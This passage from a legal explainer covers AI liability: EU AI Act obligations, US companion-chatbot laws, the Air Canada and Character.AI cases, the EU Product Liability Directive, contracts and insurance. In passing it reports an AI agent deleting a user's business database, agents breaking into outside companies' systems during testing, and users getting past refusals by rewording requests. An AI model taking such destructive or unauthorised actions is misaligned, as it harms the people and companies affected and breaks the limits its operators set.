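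A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material. It also does so if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse. Possible measures listed in the preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

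Suppose a clothing retailer fine-tunes an open image model so that customers can see themselves in its clothes. The preamble allows try-on applications if they expose no intimate parts. If customers can upload a stranger's photograph and reliably get a nude picture by rewording the request, whether the product is legal depends on the retailer's safeguards. The retailer can't rely only on the lab's tests, because its own fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so the retailer needs records of its own adversarial tests, filters and response to complaints.

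Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An employee who produces such an image by accident does not break it, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate. The pharmacy's assistant produces only text, so this ban is unlikely to affect it.

### When the rules begin

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
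| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission can fine model providers |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for older systems |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses on the Annex III list |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

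A recruiting company can't yet rely on the suppliers' new duty to help under Article 25, because that article belongs to the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. Most of these rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates are largely exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A recruiting tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for some time. This favours companies that launch early, and it may discourage them from making useful improvements later. The exemption may not last long for products built on hosted models, because the company has to replace the model when the supplier retires it, and the new model could well count as a significant change.

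### Chatbot operators in the United States

American states have taken a narrower approach and regulate particular kinds of chatbot. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to the operator of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. It applies whether the operator trained the model, fine-tuned it or only rents access to it.

That law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexually explicit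 content and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must start reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027, and injured users can sue.

SB 243 exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant. That exemption would be doubtful if the chain added a daily check-in that chatted with lonely patients about their lives to encourage them to take their tablets. A talking toy like Kumma is less likely to be exempt, because the law exempts simple voice assistants but not devices that sustain a relationship with the user or are likely to provoke an emotional response.

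Other states' laws, as enacted, reach different products.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in effect since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; remind users that they are talking to an AI |
| Maine's chatbot disclosure law (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | Disclose the AI if a reasonable consumer could take it for a human |
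| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | Among others, people in licensed occupations | Disclose generative AI prominently in high-risk interactions, such as personal medical advice |
| California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI | Don't imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice |

Maine's and Utah's laws are more relevant to a pharmacy than SB 243. California's AB 489 would also apply to the shop owner who told the assistant to present itself as an experienced pharmacist, even if every dose were correct. The chain could share the blame if its API allowed that instruction.

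The federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. One attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal for a federal law to override them. Under the order, this proposal should not override state laws protecting children, which would leave at least part of SB 243 in place.

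An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can exempt a company from one, so the company should check for a new federal law or ruling before it launches, and otherwise comply with the law of every state where it has users.

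## Who pays when the product causes harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so a customer injured by a wrong dose has to bring her own claim for compensation. She can usually base it on negligence, liability for defective products or a contract, and often on more than one of these. The details vary between countries.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|
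| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss | Anyone whose carelessness contributed |
| Defective product | The product was defective and the defect caused her damage; carelessness doesn't matter | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers |
| Contract | The company made her a binding promise and broke it, which caused her loss | Usually only the company she dealt with |

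### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

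Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had proved all of this.

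Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the company's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

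Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision, so other judges don't have to follow it. But its reasoning is simple enough that they probably will. The case is less useful for deciding what a chatbot's supplier owes, because Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and Moffatt claimed only against the airline.

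### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, and Garcia alleged that the app's model had also begun there. Character Technologies had its own model instead of building on another company's, but the lawsuit still raised the question of when a supplier of AI technology is responsible for harm caused by someone else's product.

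In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish what Google had done.

Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The judge held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and supplied computing services without which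 the product would not have existed. The judge found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. The judge accepted that internal Google research into LaMDA's dangers could show knowledge. Google's cloud services could count as substantial assistance because the complaint alleged that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs, whereas routine services that anyone can buy would not have counted.

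The defendants argued that the app was a service and not a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so the judge divided the claims. Garcia could bring product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. For negligence, she found it enough that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control.

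The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached trial. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that they didn't disclose the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The agreement covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

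Google had denied creating or managing any component of the app. Garcia's lawyer called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That fairly describes the 2025 ruling, but no jury or appeal court tested the theory. The theory would also be harder to use against a lab that sells the same API to everyone and doesn't help design its customers' products. Against such a lab, a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

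More recent lawsuits don't yet help much. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, 2026, some of which allege dangerous medical advice, but all of them concern OpenAI's own products. Courts have decided very few cases about products built on another company's model, so a lawyer advising the pharmacy chain has to argue largely by analogy.

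### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *On liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other.

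A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the needs of the intended users. They must also consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line under the chat box warning of possible mistakes would therefore not protect the pharmacy chain if the assistant gave dangerous doses.

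The chain's best defence might be that a wrong dose is only information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. But unlike a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, the assistant computes an answer for each customer. According to the Directive's preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". A claimant could also blame the assistant's design, such as its lack of a check for kidney disease, much as Garcia blamed the app's lack of age checks. The claimant seems to have the better argument, though courts have yet to rule on it under the new Directive.

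### Getting the evidence

An injured customer can't inspect a model, so the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and states that she doesn't have to explain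 how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules make record-keeping more important for the pharmacy chain. A claimant normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The chain planned to delete the full text of conversations after 30 days, so it will struggle to rebut the account of a claimant who has a screenshot. Keeping every health conversation for years would be bad for privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep test results and component versions for much longer than conversations, and to preserve a conversation as soon as anyone complains about it.

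### Components, modifications and updates

The customer can claim from the maker of the finished product and from the maker of any component whose defect made the product defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, though she can collect it only once. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For example, the lab could argue that its model was adequate and that the chain should have added a check for kidney disease.

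The lab may have a simpler defence, because the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the original developer isn't. It is unclear how courts will apply this exemption to a company that gives away a model's weights partly to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will also have to decide whether weights count as open-source software when the developer keeps the training data and code secret.

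A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part that its modification didn't affect. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. This test doesn't use the AI Act's compute threshold for becoming a model provider, so even a small fine-tuning run could be a substantial modification.

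A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A lab that hosts a model and changes it every few months can therefore still be liable for defects that arise later. So can the chain, because it controls the assistant. If an attacker tampers with a leaflet and exploits a weakness in the assistant, the chain still owes the customer the full amount.

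Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would not help a company that did not know fine-tuning can weaken refusals, because researchers published that finding in 2023.

### When the new rules start

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, so none had missed the deadline as of December 5. If a country does miss it, its residents may have to wait for the national law before they can sue a company under the new rules, because claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

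Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone later substantially modifies them, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. A software update can count as a substantial modification. If the chain launched its assistant in November 2026, its customers would at first have to bring claims under the old rules, which don't expressly mention software. A later move to a different base model could bring the assistant under the new rules, unless the chain had foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

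### Losses the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes, so it would not have covered Jason Lemkin's loss when Replit's agent deleted his business database, even if that had happened in Europe. Lost money, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Moffatt, or a job applicant whom a recruiting tool unfairly rejected, would therefore need to claim under another law.

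ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. This gap matters more when agents can spend money. *Agents IA* also reports that on October 13 the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses resulting from giving an agent their login details.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in liability claims involving AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on October 6, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The EU still has no general civil liability law specifically for AI.

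The dispute reopened in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing. In a European Parliament debate that October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also repeatedly defended the Act as sufficient for the risks of AI agents.

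Kokalari and Virkkunen have a reasonable argument if the aim is prevention, since much of the Act has yet to apply. But the Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. If an agent breaks into a company during a lab's internal test, the company can't rely on the Product Liability Directive either, because only individuals can claim under it. The company would have to prove negligence under national law, without the help with evidence that the Directive gives consumers.

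### What contracts can shift

Companies use contracts to decide which of them bears a loss. Under the Directive, no contract can limit what an injured person may claim, but a company that has paid compensation may try to recover the money from another company. Whether it succeeds depends largely on a few standard contract clauses.

A cap limits the total that one company can owe the other, often to a year's fees. A disclaimer removes promises about quality. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's losses from certain claims by outsiders. To collect, the other company must usually report the claim promptly, let the company that made the promise run the defence, and not have broken the contract itself. A company that ignores an incident report for two months may fail to meet these conditions and lose its indemnity.

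In early 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and disclaimed most warranties. Both companies offered to defend customers against intellectual property claims, such as copyright suits, but not against injury claims. They excluded certain modifications and combinations with other companies' technology from that protection, which matters to anyone who builds a product around a model.

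The terms differed in what customers had to cover in return. OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the applications they built. Anthropic's customers had to indemnify it against claims related to their inputs or to uses that broke its rules. As written, OpenAI's requirement was worse for a careful developer, because it could apply even when the developer had followed every policy. Both companies revise their terms and negotiate with large customers, so a buyer should compare the current versions.

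Companies that download open weights usually get even less protection from the developer. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT supply the material "as is" and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows.

The Directive specifically allows a manufacturer and a very small or small software company to agree that the manufacturer won't recover from the company any compensation it pays a victim. It has no similar provision for large companies, so national courts will have to decide how far a large lab's liability cap protects it when a manufacturer that has compensated a victim tries to recover the money.

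### Insurance with a hole in it

A company's ordinary liability insurance may not cover the losses that its contracts leave it with. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy, which applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers worry partly that one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

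In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a specialist policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from underperforming AI tools. The pharmacy chain should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers injuries from the assistant's answers. It should require the small pharmacies to do the same, because an indemnity from a shop is worth little if the shop's insurer won't pay and the shop has no money.

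### A wrong dose in a small pharmacy

Suppose a customer of a small pharmacy writes in its app that she has kidney disease and asks how much ibuprofen she can take. The request goes through the chain's API, and the assistant gives the standard adult dose. She follows the advice for a week and ends up in hospital with kidney damage. Her medical costs, lost wages and pain come to €40,000. The shop pays the chain €200 a month, and their contract caps the chain's liability to the shop at a year's fees, or €2,400. (All of this is invented, and it happens in an EU country that has put the Directive into law.)

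| Whom she can sue | Best route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The small pharmacy | Negligence, or contract if the advice was part of a sale | The shop may have had no reason to distrust the assistant |
| The pharmacy chain | Defective product | The chain may argue that a dose is only information |
| The lab | Defective component | The open-source exemption, and proof that the model itself was at fault |

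She would probably do best to sue the chain. She has no contract with it, but the Directive doesn't require one. The shop, as a distributor, is liable under the Directive only if it can't name the chain or another responsible supplier within a month of her asking. The shop would be liable as a manufacturer if it had put its own brand on the assistant.

If she wins against the chain, it pays €40,000, and its contract with the shop doesn't protect it from her claim. If she sues the shop for negligence, the shop pays €40,000 and then seeks to recover the money from the chain. If the cap holds, the shop recovers €2,400 and loses €37,600. The customer's choice of defendant could decide which business survives, even though the mistake is the same. A small pharmacy should insist on an indemnity for injuries that the assistant causes, with a much higher cap.

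How much the chain can recover depends on the cause. If its own fine-tuning made the model less cautious, the comparison between the old and new versions would help the lab prove that the defect came later. The chain would then bear the loss alone. If the fault was already in the lab's original weights, the chain would probably still bear the loss, because of the open-source exemption and a licence that excludes liability.

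Now suppose the cause was the shop owner's paragraph telling the assistant always to give a specific dose. If the chain's API accepted the paragraph as a permitted setting, the chain arguably authorised the change, which would put the modification within its control and leave it liable to the customer. The chain could try to recover the damages from the shop if their contract made the shop responsible for its own instructions. But if the owner slipped the paragraph into customers' messages after the chain had forbidden it, the shop may have substantially modified the product outside the chain's control, and the customer could then sue the shop as a manufacturer.

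If she also made the injury worse herself, for instance by taking twice the dose she was given, the court could reduce her compensation.

### Should the lab or the application developer pay?

The best argument for making model developers pay is that they can sometimes prevent the same harm far more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a flaw in a model causes an average of €500 of harm a year in each of 10,000 products, or €5 million in total (again, invented figures). Each application developer could work around it for €2,000 a year, but none would spend €2,000 to save €500. The model developer could fix it for €1 million a year. If the law makes only the application developers pay, nobody has a financial reason to fix the flaw. Model developers also tend to have more money than application developers, so a victim is more likely to collect compensation from them.

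The same reasoning favours liability for application developers when the flaw is in their part of the product. The lab can't correct the chain's leaflets or add a kidney check to the chain's server. If the lab had to pay for such mistakes, it would probably raise its prices, forbid medical uses or stop releasing weights, which would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones. The application developer also chooses the use, advertises the product and earns money from it. The customer knows who the developer is but may not know which model the product uses.

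Both arguments assume that someone can identify which component failed, and this is often the hardest part of the case. The Directive spares the victim this task by letting her claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer and leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. That is better for her than having to choose the right defendant. It should also encourage whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply to do so, provided the company that pays first can recover the money from the one at fault.

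Caps and disclaimers weaken that incentive. If each of the 10,000 application developers can recover only €50 a year from the lab, the lab pays €500,000, which is less than the €1 million the fix would cost. The application developers bear the other €4.5 million, so the lab has no financial reason to fix the flaw. Lawmakers could bar large labs from relying on a cap when the injury came from a defect that only the lab could have fixed. Such a rule would raise the price of models, and courts would still need evidence from inside the lab to apply it.

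Two recent proposals focus on more dramatic dangers and don't seem designed for a customer who took the wrong dose of ibuprofen because an 8-billion-parameter model overlooked her kidney disease. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. A bipartisan group of US senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
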